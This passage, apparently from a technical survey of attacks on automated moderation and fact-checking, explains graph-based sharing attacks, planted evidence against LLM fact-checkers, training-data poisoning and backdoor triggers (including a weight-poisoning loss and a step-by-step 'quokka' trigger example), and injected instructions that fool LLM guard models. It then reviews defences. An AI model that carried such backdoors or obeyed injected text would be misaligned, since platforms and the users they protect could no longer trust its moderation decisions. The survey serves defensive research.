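In a direct attack, controlled accounts share the fake story itself. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared it go on to share real news, which improves their record and makes the fake story look more credible. Wang and colleagues concentrated on indirect attacks because they are less conspicuous.

They simulated three groups of accounts. Bots had shared only one story, cyborgs (accounts run partly by people and partly by software) had shared more than ten, and crowd workers had shared more than 20, all of them real news stories. For 62 target stories about politics, the attacker controlled 100 bots, 50 cyborgs and 20 crowd workers. For 1,547 stories about celebrities, the three groups totalled 1,600 accounts. Each group learned by trial and error which shares would flip a surrogate classifier's decision, much as XARELLO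 learns which words to change.

The table gives the share of fake stories that each type of detector classified as real after an indirect attack.

| Detector | Politics, random shares | Politics, learned shares | Celebrities, random shares | Celebrities, learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45% | 92% | 28% | 64% |
| GAT | 14% | 33% | 6% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 13% | 28% | 25% | 36% |

GCN is the most vulnerable because it uses a weighted average, which a few extreme neighbours can shift. The other results are less alarming than they look, because the detectors were only 80% to 88% accurate before the attack. The success rate counts every wrong answer after the attack, so it may include errors that the detectors already made. The attacker also knew the type of detector and could see the whole network, with labels for every story.

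The attack worked less often on widely shared stories, as in the simplified example. With ten crowd-worker accounts, it got 30% of fake political stories past GCN if they had fewer than ten shares, but only 6% if they had at least 100. For GAT, the figures were 16% and 3%. But even a story that later reaches millions starts with few shares, so the attack could still help it through an early check. A platform would have to check again as the story spread.

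Newer attacks need less knowledge of the detector or coordinate the accounts better. The attack in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) creates fake interactions and doesn't require knowledge of how the detector builds its network. The attack in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) combines direct and indirect shares and links the accounts to other fake stories related to the target.

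Language-model agents could run such accounts. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes simulated campaigns in which agents coordinate their posts and comments over several rounds. In *TrendSim* (2024), for instance, attacker agents post malicious comments on trending topics, some of them meant to stir up conflict. But these agents target simulated users, so the experiment is not evidence that they can fool a detector.

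### Fact-checkers and planted evidence

An automated fact-checker picks out a claim, retrieves evidence and produces a verdict, often with an explanation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) sorts 53 published attacks by what the attacker changes. The examples below use the false claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica".

| What the attacker changes | Attacks | Example |
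|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | Calls Bowie by his birth name, David Jones, so that the search misses pages about him |
| The evidence | 13 | Publishes a page asserting that no shop outside Jamaica stocked his records |
| Both | 2 | Pairs the claim "David Bowie sold records worldwide" with invented evidence that he sold them only in Jamaica |

Only attacks on the evidence leave the post unchanged. Claim attacks reword the post to evade detection, and they can target the search for evidence as well as the verdict. When researchers rephrased claims in casual language, the share of relevant Wikipedia documents that one search tool found fell from 90% to 72%. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) extends this approach to language models that search the web, using claims designed to produce misleading search terms or disrupt the model's reasoning.

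Many of the claim attacks come from FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest in which some teams built fact-checkers, others wrote claims to break them, and others tried to repair the weaknesses. The contest's main score gave credit for a verdict only if the system had also found the right evidence. In an attack called Fact Mixing, the language model GPT-2 blended facts from several sources into one claim. According to Liu and colleagues, this attack prevented the systems from finding the right evidence, so they scored zero even when the verdict was right.

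The pair attacks test whether a model uses the evidence. In the Bowie pair, the right answer is "refuted", because the invented evidence contradicts the claim. A model that has learned to classify claims as true when they lack words like "only" or "did not" will answer "supported". Such pairs cut accuracy by more than 20 points, to below 60%. Someone posting on a social network rarely controls both the claim and the evidence, so these pairs show a weakness in the models more than a likely attack.

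Liu and colleagues found defences for only 13 of the 53 attacks. Of the 13 attacks on evidence, only two had defences. One helped the search handle irrelevant articles and the other helped models detect when evidence was missing, but neither dealt with fabricated documents.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact2Fiction*, tested fabricated evidence on two fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which use language models to split a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. One of their examples is the false claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening:

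1. The attacker submits the claim. The fact-checker refutes it, explaining that the bill puts minor limits on community gardens but lets people grow food for themselves.
2. A language model splits the claim into questions, such as whether the bill says that gardening is banned and how the public reacted.
3. It plans a false answer to each question, aimed at the fact-checker's stated reason. A plain "yes, gardening is restricted" would leave that reason standing. The planned answer is that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit private gardens too.
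4. It writes short texts that support these answers, with more texts for the questions that mattered most to the verdict. It also adds likely search terms so that the fact-checker will find them.

The attacker divides the texts among the questions in proportion to each question's importance. Suppose the attacker has eight texts and rates the question about the ban at 3 and the one about public reaction at 1 (invented ratings). The ban then gets 8 × 3/4 = 6 texts and public reaction gets 2.

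Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine texts, so 1% means about eight planted texts of up to 30 words each. The table shows how often the attacks reversed a correct verdict, in either direction. "Simple" is a basic system that searches for the whole claim at once.

| Planted texts | DEFAME | InFact | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions that the claim is true (or false), 1% | 18% | 15% | 24% |
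| PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on the whole claim, 1% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Fact2Fiction, 1% | 42% | 46% | 43% |
| Fact2Fiction, 8% | 64% | 60% | 66% |

Splitting the claim gave some protection against PoisonedRAG but almost none against an attacker who also split the claim. The planted texts were 1% of the collection but 65% of what DEFAME retrieved, because the search returns the five texts closest to each query and the attacker wrote the planted texts to match those queries.

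The fact-checker's published reasons helped the attack mainly when texts were scarce. At 1%, the attack reversed 46% of InFact's verdicts when it used the reasons to prioritise questions, and 34% when it divided the texts evenly among them. With a filter that removed clusters of suspiciously similar texts, the attack still reversed 27%.

The correct label for a claim has to come from outside the collection, because a platform wants to know whether the bill actually bans gardening. Judged only on what it found, a fact-checker misled in this way has arguably made no mistake, since most of that evidence did support the claim. Under BODEGA's labels, which depend on the supplied evidence, planted texts could even change the correct answer. He and colleagues call the attack poisoning because it contaminates the collection. It is still evasion, because the models' training data are unchanged, even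 though the false evidence is outside the post.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers put the texts straight into a stored collection. The collection's documents come from Google searches covering almost 400,000 sources, some of which let anyone publish, so planting a page is plausible. But on the live web, a search engine would also have to index the page and rank it highly enough for the fact-checker to retrieve it. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen.

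### Does context cost more to fake than a word?

One argument for these detectors is that anybody can change a word for free, whereas faking an audience takes accounts, time and perhaps money. This is convincing for sharing networks. In the political test, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker nearly three accounts for every target story, and most fake stories still failed to get past two of the three detectors. They rate bots as cheap and crowd workers as expensive, but don't say what the accounts would cost. The accounts came from existing Twitter data, so nobody had to buy them, build up their history or keep the platform from closing them.

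The argument is much weaker for comments. An attack on a new article may need only one comment, which a small open model can write. Changing a word also takes effort if the attacker has to find out which word to change. TextFooler needed 329 queries per text against Perspective, while Tong and colleagues wrote their comments without querying the detector. Attackers do need more comments as genuine replies accumulate. At MALCOM's ratio of two malicious comments for every five genuine ones, an article with 20 genuine replies needs eight malicious ones. The 50 messages in the reply-tree attack would be easy to write, but posting them from one account would be conspicuous.

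Planted evidence also takes little effort to write, since eight texts of 30 words are together shorter than many news articles. Getting them into the search results is probably harder, and language models don't remove that obstacle.

Cheap machine-written text therefore weakens the objection when a detector treats all comments alike. A platform could make attacks more expensive by giving more weight to comments from established accounts, or by allowing only verified users to comment, as Le and colleagues suggest. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, crowd workers' accounts, which had clean records, were the most effective for the same budget. Trusting established accounts more would also make them more valuable to an attacker.

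## Poisoned training data, hidden triggers and injected instructions

All the attacks described so far, including planted evidence for fact-checkers, leave the classifier as it was and change what it receives. An attacker can also change what the classifier does. "My neighbour is a clueless muppet" can then stay online correctly spelled and with no disguise. People often confuse four versions of this:

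| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Which posts the classifier gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poison that lowers accuracy | Misleading training examples | Many posts, from all users |
| Backdoor | Training examples, or a whole model, that tie a chosen trigger to a label | Only posts that contain the trigger |
| False reports | Complaints about harmless posts, or claims that harmful ones are fine | None, unless the reports influence the training labels |
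| Injected instruction | Text that an LLM moderator obeys instead of judging | The post that contains the text |

Attackers can use false reports to corrupt the training data, so these reports can produce either of the first two results. An injected instruction requires no access to training, which makes it a kind of evasion. Like a backdoor trigger, it is an odd phrase that flips the decision, but a trigger works only on a poisoned model, while an instruction may work on any model that can interpret it.

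In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. Operators would soon notice such a failure. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs (*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026).

### How a backdoor works

Suppose the attacker chooses "quokka", the name of a small marsupial, as the trigger.

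1. The word has to be rare. A common one would set off the backdoor by accident, and somebody would investigate.
2. The attacker gets a number of insults containing "quokka" into the training data with the label 0.
3. In training, "clueless" and "muppet" usually go with the label 1, but not when "quokka" is present. The classifier therefore learns numbers for "quokka" that outweigh the insult.
4. The developers test the classifier on ordinary posts. Hardly any contain "quokka", so the accuracy looks normal.
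5. Once the classifier is in use, the post about the neighbour still scores 0.91. With "quokka" added at the end, it might score 0.03 (an invented figure).

Poisoning the training data so that the classifier accepts the word "muppet" would let everyone use it as an insult, while this backdoor helps only people who know the trigger. Adding "love" to an insult also lowered its score, but the attackers found that weakness in the classifiers rather than planting it. A trigger can also be a whole sentence or a style of writing, so there is no strange word to spot.

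### Backdoors in downloaded models

Many developers download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on their own labelled posts. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a backdoor in the downloaded model survives this. The attacker controls neither the developer's posts nor the fine-tuning, which might overwrite the backdoor. To prevent that, they trained the poisoned model to minimise:

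L_P + λ × max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

L_P is large when a text with the trigger doesn't get the label the attacker wants. The other term compares two gradients, one for the backdoor and one for the expected fine-tuning. If they push the model's parameters in opposite directions, their product is negative and the penalty grows. λ sets the penalty's weight. Before this training, Kurita and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent each trigger word with the average for ten words typical of the desired label. Fine-tuning hardly changes these numbers, because the trigger words are rare and seldom appear in the developer's data.

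The table gives the results for BERT. In the rows marked "other data", the attacker prepared the backdoor without the developer's dataset.

| Task | Harmful texts with triggers that passed, clean model | Same, poisoned model | F1 on ordinary texts, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, same data | 7% | 100% | 80.2 → 79.3 |
| Toxicity, other data (Jigsaw comments) | 7% | 97% | 80.2 → 80.7 |
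| Toxicity, other data (tweets) | 7% | 100% | 80.2 → 80.9 |
| Spam, same data | 0.4% | 58% | 99.0 → 98.8 |
| Spam, other data | 0.4% | 61% | 99.0 → 68.8 |

A developer checking the toxicity model's F1 would have had no reason to be suspicious. The spam backdoor was weaker, and when the attacker lacked the developer's data, it damaged the model's performance so much that anyone would have noticed. Kurita and colleagues think this is because spam contains many strong signals, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers. They inserted three trigger words into each toxic post and 30 into each spam e-mail, or about one for every eleven words, so readers would probably have noticed the triggers.

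Their suggested defence is to insert each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and look for rare words that flip the decision unusually often. In the toxicity test, the triggers stood out clearly. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) then made such backdoors harder to remove by poisoning the lower layers, which ordinary fine-tuning barely changes, and harder to detect by using combinations of words as triggers. This kind of attack can reach a small forum that downloads a ready-made toxicity model from a stranger, but not a platform that trains its own base model.

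### What the figure of 250 documents means

Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as the amount of training text grows. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish.

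Training on 250 poisoned documents made models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker can plausibly place that many, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that pages with open comment forms make up a significant part of the web that crawlers can reach.

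The experiment gives little direct evidence about moderation, because none of the models was a moderation classifier. Producing gibberish is also a cruder change than passing an insult as harmless, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. A similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

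In their fine-tuning experiment, which is closer to moderation, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Refusing or answering is a choice between two responses, much like a moderation decision, so a fixed number of examples, not necessarily close to 250, may well be enough to poison a fine-tuned LLM moderator too.

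### When reports become labels

Platforms have to keep retraining their classifiers to catch new words such as "unalive". *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes moderation as a continuing loop of labelling, detection, review and auditing. If the decisions from one round become labels for the next, anyone who can influence the decisions can influence the classifier. Meta's LLM moderators, for instance, learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals.

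Spammers have tried to poison the training data of Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein (2018) of Google reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any succeeded.

People also file false complaints about harmless posts. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, studied mass reporting, the automated flagging of creators' posts to get the posts removed and the creators' accounts banned. Mass reporting harms creators immediately, but it poisons training data only if the removals are used as labels. A moderator interviewed for *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) liked the idea of communities correcting a hate-speech model, but pointed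 out that bad actors could deliberately give it false data.

How many false labels would it take? If a class has N genuine examples and the attacker wants false ones to make up a share p of it, the number to add is:

m = p × N / (1 − p)

The Implicit Hate Corpus, a research dataset used by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, has 5,842 hateful posts and 13,291 normal ones. For its hateful class, the formula gives:

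| Share of the hateful class that is false | False labels needed | Share of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 308 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 650 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5,842 | 23% |

An attacker needs fewer false labels to corrupt a smaller class. If only 10,000 of a platform's million training posts were hateful, 1,112 other posts falsely labelled hateful would make up a tenth of that class but only about 0.1% of all the data. Targeting a single word takes even fewer. If "muppet" appears in 200 training posts and 180 of them are labelled 1, adding 160 posts that contain the word and are labelled 0 would split it evenly between the two labels.

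However, a report becomes a label only if reviewers uphold it. If they wrongly upheld one false report in 20, an attacker would need 13,000 reports to get 650 false labels. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 130 accounts. Bursztein also advises comparing each new classifier with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content before launch. These checks should reveal a loss of accuracy, but they would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set.

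A platform can also keep users' reports out of the labels. In *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020), the labels come only from editors, and users' reports are inputs to the classifier. False reports can still affect which posts the editors review.

False reports of harmless posts add only the label 1, but they might make a classifier miss harmful posts as well as raise false alarms. *Rapid Poison* (2026) produced missed detections in a safety classifier for chatbot requests by poisoning 1% of its training data, using only examples labelled as harmful. The classifier then missed 87% of harmful requests that contained material chosen by the attacker. *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted attack on classifiers of misogynistic language.

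Language models now label training data too. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models labelled 48,330 texts for media bias by majority vote. If a platform labelled posts this way, an attacker could corrupt the labels without reporting any posts. The next classifier would be trained on wrong labels for any posts disguised well enough to fool the labelling models.

### Text that an LLM moderator obeys

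An LLM moderator receives the platform's rule and the user's post in the same text input, and it may treat part of the post as instructions. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested this on guard models, which are small LLM moderators that screen text for chatbots and other AI systems. The first test used 75 harmful requests that a guard called Shieldstral had flagged with high confidence. Adding an instruction to disregard the request got none of them past the guard, but a stronger form that led the guard to judge a harmless text instead got all 75 through.

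Kanwat then tried 52 variants of the stronger form on five guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Plain instructions got at most 7% of the flagged texts past four of the guards and 20% past the fifth, Google's ShieldGemma. The best variant for each guard got at least 93% through. Choosing the best of 52 afterwards overstates the attack's success, but a variant chosen before the final test still got 72% to 100% through. These rates cover only texts that the guards normally catch, and ShieldGemma missed 72% of the harmful texts even without an attack.

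Kanwat retrained Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to under 2%, even for variants of the attack that were left out of the training. But an attack program that could see the retrained guard's scores still evaded it on 47 of 50 texts. For 26 of those, adding ordinary harmless text was enough.

False feedback can also mislead automated moderators that accept corrections from human reviewers. Lu and colleagues had language models judge posts, then showed them a false objection, written in the style of a reviewer, that distorted the rule and gave a misleading explanation. The table shows the share of posts each model classified correctly before and after the objection.

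| Model | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% → 64% | 80% → 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |

False objections made three of the four models much more likely to label a harmless post hateful than to label a hateful one harmless. Telling Qwen3-8B to judge again without relying on the feedback raised its overall accuracy from 22% to 44%. Showing it an honest objection before the false one raised accuracy to 54%, but only because the model then labelled nearly everything hateful, including 92% of the normal posts. Ordinary users can't send feedback to a moderation model as reviewers, but an appeal form might let them do something similar if the platform passes their text to the model.

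Research on language models that grade other texts has produced more remedies, but none is complete. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recommend a committee of different models, but they also found that 50% to 63% of attacks transferred between models, so the same attack could fool several members. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt template alone can change robustness by up to 40 percentage points. For detecting phishing sites, *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) combines a more resistant prompt with a list of trusted sites and a check on the model's output. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), single filters let a significant share of attacks through, and combining them helped but did not solve the problem.

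### Are such attacks rare or just secret?

There is little public evidence from deployed systems, and most of it concerns attempts rather than confirmed successes. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 injected instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, and it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker.

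In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs web infrastructure, found scripts containing thousands of lines of false assurances addressed to its AI detection. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts with similar comments inserted. Twenty comments cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. But when comments made up more than a quarter of a file, the models detected 99% of the scripts, because so many assurances looked suspicious. An instruction added to a short post would also make up much of the text, so it might likewise make the post easier to detect.

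Neither case involved posts on a social network. Google searched billions of web pages for injected instructions but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google also acknowledges that its method might miss unusual forms of injection. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a backdoor or an injected instruction defeating a social network's moderation.

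The lack of public cases involving false reports is more likely due to secrecy than to rarity. The Gmail attempts became public because a Google employee described them, and other platforms have little reason to tell attackers what they have noticed. Backdoors may be rare, since attackers can easily use a coded word like "unalive" instead, without access to training data. But a working backdoor doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary posts, so a platform could have one without knowing it. Injected instructions have had less time to spread because they work only on LLM moderators, and Meta announced its wider move to those only in March 2026.

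## Cleaning the input, retraining and provable guarantees

The simplest defence against an altered post such as "My neighbour is a cluless muppet" is to put the missing letter back before the text reaches the classifier. A platform can also train the classifier on altered posts, or design it so that small alterations can be proved to have only a limited effect on its output. Each of these defences stops some attacks, but they can cause new errors on ordinary posts, and attackers can get round them.

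### Cleaning the text

Cleaning usually starts with a table of lookalike characters. A program replaces a Cyrillic "е" with the Latin letter it resembles, deletes invisible characters, and turns "4" into "a" inside a word. This takes hardly any computing time and undoes every substitution in the table.

Correcting spelling is harder because the program has to guess the intended word. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. It builds on a design that represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Mupept" and "muppet" have the same representation, so swapping the inner letters has no effect. When letters are missing or added, the model uses the rest of the sentence to guess the word.

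Without the recognition model, one well-chosen character change per text cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the recognition model in front, accuracy was 75%, better than with ordinary spelling checkers or adversarial training. Pruthi and colleagues found that a more accurate recognition model did not always protect the classifier better. Protection also depends, roughly, on how many different outputs an attacker can get from the recognition model by varying the misspelling, since each one is another chance to fool the classifier.

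Spellings that people invented, such as those in ANTHRO's collection, usually still fool classifiers after spelling correction. Synonyms such as "ignorant" also get through because they are spelled correctly.

Lookalikes may also be a small part of the problem. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined abuse among fans of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some disguise or variation. Only 5% used homophones or lookalikes, while 26% used the community's own slang and memes.

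For homophones, the study proposes converting posts to pinyin and looking for matches with known vulgar terms. For slang, it proposes a word list, starting with about 320 Chinese and 85 English terms. Each week, a program would collect new expressions, a language model would assess them and people would review the candidates. This list needs constant updating, unlike a table of lookalike characters, which rarely changes.

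### When cleaning changes the meaning

A cleaning program can also destroy a distinction that matters. These invented examples show how:

| Original | After cleaning | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Looser lent me his hedge trimmer | Mr Loser lent me his hedge trimmer | A Swiss surname became an insult |
| My neighbour is a numpty | My neighbour is a empty | A Scots word for a fool disappeared, and the insult with it |
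| сор (Russian for "litter") | cop | A Russian word became an English one |

The program can easily avoid the Russian error by replacing lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, such as "muppet" with one Cyrillic letter. Errors with names and dialect are harder to prevent. If the program leaves "Looser" unchanged because it is a surname, it also misses the misspelling in "You're such a looser".

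A platform could score both the original and the cleaned text and act on the higher score. A classifier trained to recognise "numpty" could then still detect it, but Mr Looser's neighbour would still get a false alarm. Most of these errors would affect people with unusual names and people who write in dialect, and they could easily go unnoticed in a single accuracy figure for the whole platform.

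### Detecting tampered text

A platform can try to detect that someone has tampered with a post, instead of repairing it. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, noticed that hiding a few random words in an adversarial example often restores the correct decision. This is probably because most attack programs stop as soon as the decision flips, which leaves the score just below the threshold, at 0.48 for example. A detector could therefore hide random words several times and flag the post if the decision keeps changing.

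The detector would also flag ordinary posts near the threshold. Suppose one post in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of other posts. In a million posts, it would catch 900 attacks and wrongly flag 9,990 other posts. Even a correctly flagged post may not break a rule, since people also write "unalive" in advice on preventing suicide. The detector is therefore better suited to choosing posts for a closer look than to removing them.

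An attacker who knows about the test can keep searching for a version of the text that scores 0.2 instead of 0.48, so that hiding a few words no longer changes the decision. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Text-CRS* that cleaning, tamper detection and adversarial training work only against particular attacks, and that adaptive attacks can break them. A fluent rewrite by a language model may also contain nothing unusual to detect.

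### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for alterations by searching for the worst ones during training. In its general form, it looks for the parameters θ that solve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(s_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, and B(x) is the set of alterations the developers allow for. L is the penalty for a wrong score. The inner search (max) finds the alteration with the largest penalty, and the outer update (min) changes the parameters to reduce that penalty. Suppose "cluless" lowers the neighbour post's score to 0.48 and "ignorant" lowers it to 0.60. The inner search picks "cluless", and the update raises the score of that version. By the next pass, "ignorant" may be the worst alteration, so the search has to be run again.

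Searching every version of a post is impractical, because a six-word post with ten substitutes for each word has 11⁶ versions, or almost 1.8 million. Many developers therefore use the gradient to shift the numbers that represent the words in a direction that increases the classifier's error, even though the results may not match any real words. Others run an attack program in advance and add its output to the training data, which is called data augmentation.

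Zeng and colleagues tested several of these shortcuts on a news-topic classifier built from RoBERTa. TextFooler cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 15.8%. The best gradient method raised it to 24.6%, and data augmentation to 23.7%, with almost no loss on unaltered texts. On film reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 5.4% to 13.9% with the best gradient method and to 9.6% with augmentation, which lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about three points. The attack still succeeded most of the time against both defences.

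The weak point is B(x), the set of changes covered in training, because a classifier trained on synonyms may still fail on misspellings. Developers can widen the set, as SheepDog's developers did by training on rewrites in several tones, but they have to think of a change before an attacker uses it.

### People who tried to fool the model

People can try changes that no program would. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) recruited 20 annotators to write texts that would fool a hate-speech classifier. The original classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Over four rounds, the annotators wrote 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. After each round, the researchers added the new entries to the training data, and the annotators then tried to fool the retrained model.

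From the second round on, half the entries were made by changing another entry just enough to reverse its correct label. An annotator might redirect an attack from a protected group to the local council, or insert a "not". These pairs teach a classifier to distinguish hateful text from harmless text that uses nearly the same words. For the last two rounds, the annotators also looked at real hateful websites for inspiration.

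The last column of the table compares the four models on the same texts, held back from the fourth round, using F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| Round | Entries | Share that fooled that round's model | That model's F1 on fourth-round texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

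The first two models did equally well on the same texts, so the drop in the error rate from 54.7% to 34.3% doesn't show that the second model was better. Half of the second round consisted of minimal edits, which annotators made without seeing the model's answers, whereas they could see the answers when they wrote new texts. The third model was much better, and it was the first to train on the minimal edits, which suggests that they helped. The error rate barely moved in the last round, although Vidgen and colleagues point out that the annotators were becoming more skilled.

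On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. The last model classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones correctly, so it did not improve by flagging everything. Perspective classified 90% and 48% correctly. However, in the second round the researchers had suggested tricks to the annotators that resembled HateCheck's tests, which may have raised the score.

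The method needs experts, a special website and, in this case, four months of paid work. People still fooled the final model with more than a quarter of their entries.

### Switching off vulnerable parts

Adversarial training changes the whole model, but an attack may exploit only a small part of it. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* looked for such parts among the attention heads of toxicity classifiers, which are components that combine information from different words in a text. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the study each have 144 heads. The researchers attacked the models using full access to their parameters, then set the output of one head at a time to zero. They counted a head as vulnerable if this reduced the model's error on the attacked texts.

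They then switched off the two most vulnerable heads and compared the result with two kinds of retraining. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then on attacked texts.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 0% | 94%, 0% | 82%, 0% | 86%, 0% |
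| Two heads switched off | 95%, 66% | 94%, 73% | 81%, 29% | 86%, 30% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 95%, 43% | 95%, 69% | 83%, 35% | 87%, 39% |
| Data augmentation | 89%, 66% | 84%, 59% | 83%, 45% | 86%, 59% |

The two heads switched off on Jigsaw were exploited by the attack, but they were also the ones that detected abuse. Switching them off appears to help a great deal against the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. However, only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so accuracy there is a poor measure of how much abuse a model catches. When the researchers varied the share of toxic comments, RoBERTa's loss of accuracy rose from 1.7 points at 10% toxic to 36.9 points at 90%. These two figures imply that the repaired model caught about 41 percentage points less of the unaltered toxic comments.

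The results on attacked comments have a similar problem. The researchers attacked 7,400 Jigsaw comments, of which 583 were toxic, and 5,026 attacks on BERT succeeded. At least 88% of the successful attacks must therefore have made a harmless comment look toxic. A classifier that never flagged anything would label all of those harmless comments correctly and beat the 66% in the table.

The results for RoBERTa on ToxiGen are more useful, because about 45% of the successfully attacked texts were toxic. There, data augmentation did about twice as well as switching off heads and didn't reduce performance on unaltered texts. In every case, the attacked texts had been generated against the original model, so the study doesn't show how well the repaired models would resist a new attack.

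The researchers also extended the method to Llama Guard 2, a moderation model with 1,024 heads. Switching off one head raised its accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts by 37 points, but they had not yet measured how this affected its performance on unaltered text.

### Learning new disguises as they appear

A platform could retrain its classifier whenever users invent a new way to disguise comments. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContiGuard* with comments altered in nine ways, including repeated letters, lookalikes, abbreviations and distracting text around the comment. A BERT classifier trained on one kind of disguise did well on that kind but was often no better than chance on others. Training on each kind in turn made the classifier forget some of what it had learned.

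ContiGuard keeps a few examples of earlier disguises in the training data. It also uses a language model to note what a disguised comment probably means and any signs of toxicity, and it combines these notes with the comment. After all nine rounds, its average accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 78.3% for a classifier simply trained on one kind of disguise after another. Without the notes, ContiGuard reached 82.0%.

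Perspective scored 64.7% on the same disguises, but it had not trained on them. On unaltered comments, the reported losses imply that both systems were between 87% and 89% accurate. A classifier trained on all nine kinds of disguise at once scored 85.9%, so ContiGuard's main benefit is that it can learn new disguises without retraining from scratch.

The nine disguises also followed fixed rules, whereas a real attacker can revise a post after the classifier catches it. Jian and colleagues found that fine-tuning small moderation models on real posts did little to stop such an attacker.

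### A guarantee from random masking

All the defences described so far can fail against an attack their developers didn't test. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the classifier's decision on a given text. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, hides different words at random in many copies of a post, classifies each copy and takes the majority decision. The classifier is also trained on masked texts so that it can handle the missing words.

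Take a 20-word post in which an attacker has altered 2 words, and suppose each copy keeps only 2 random words. The first word kept is unaltered with probability 18/20, and the second then with probability 17/19. The probability that a copy contains neither altered word is:

(18 × 17) / (20 × 19) = 306 / 380 ≈ 0.81

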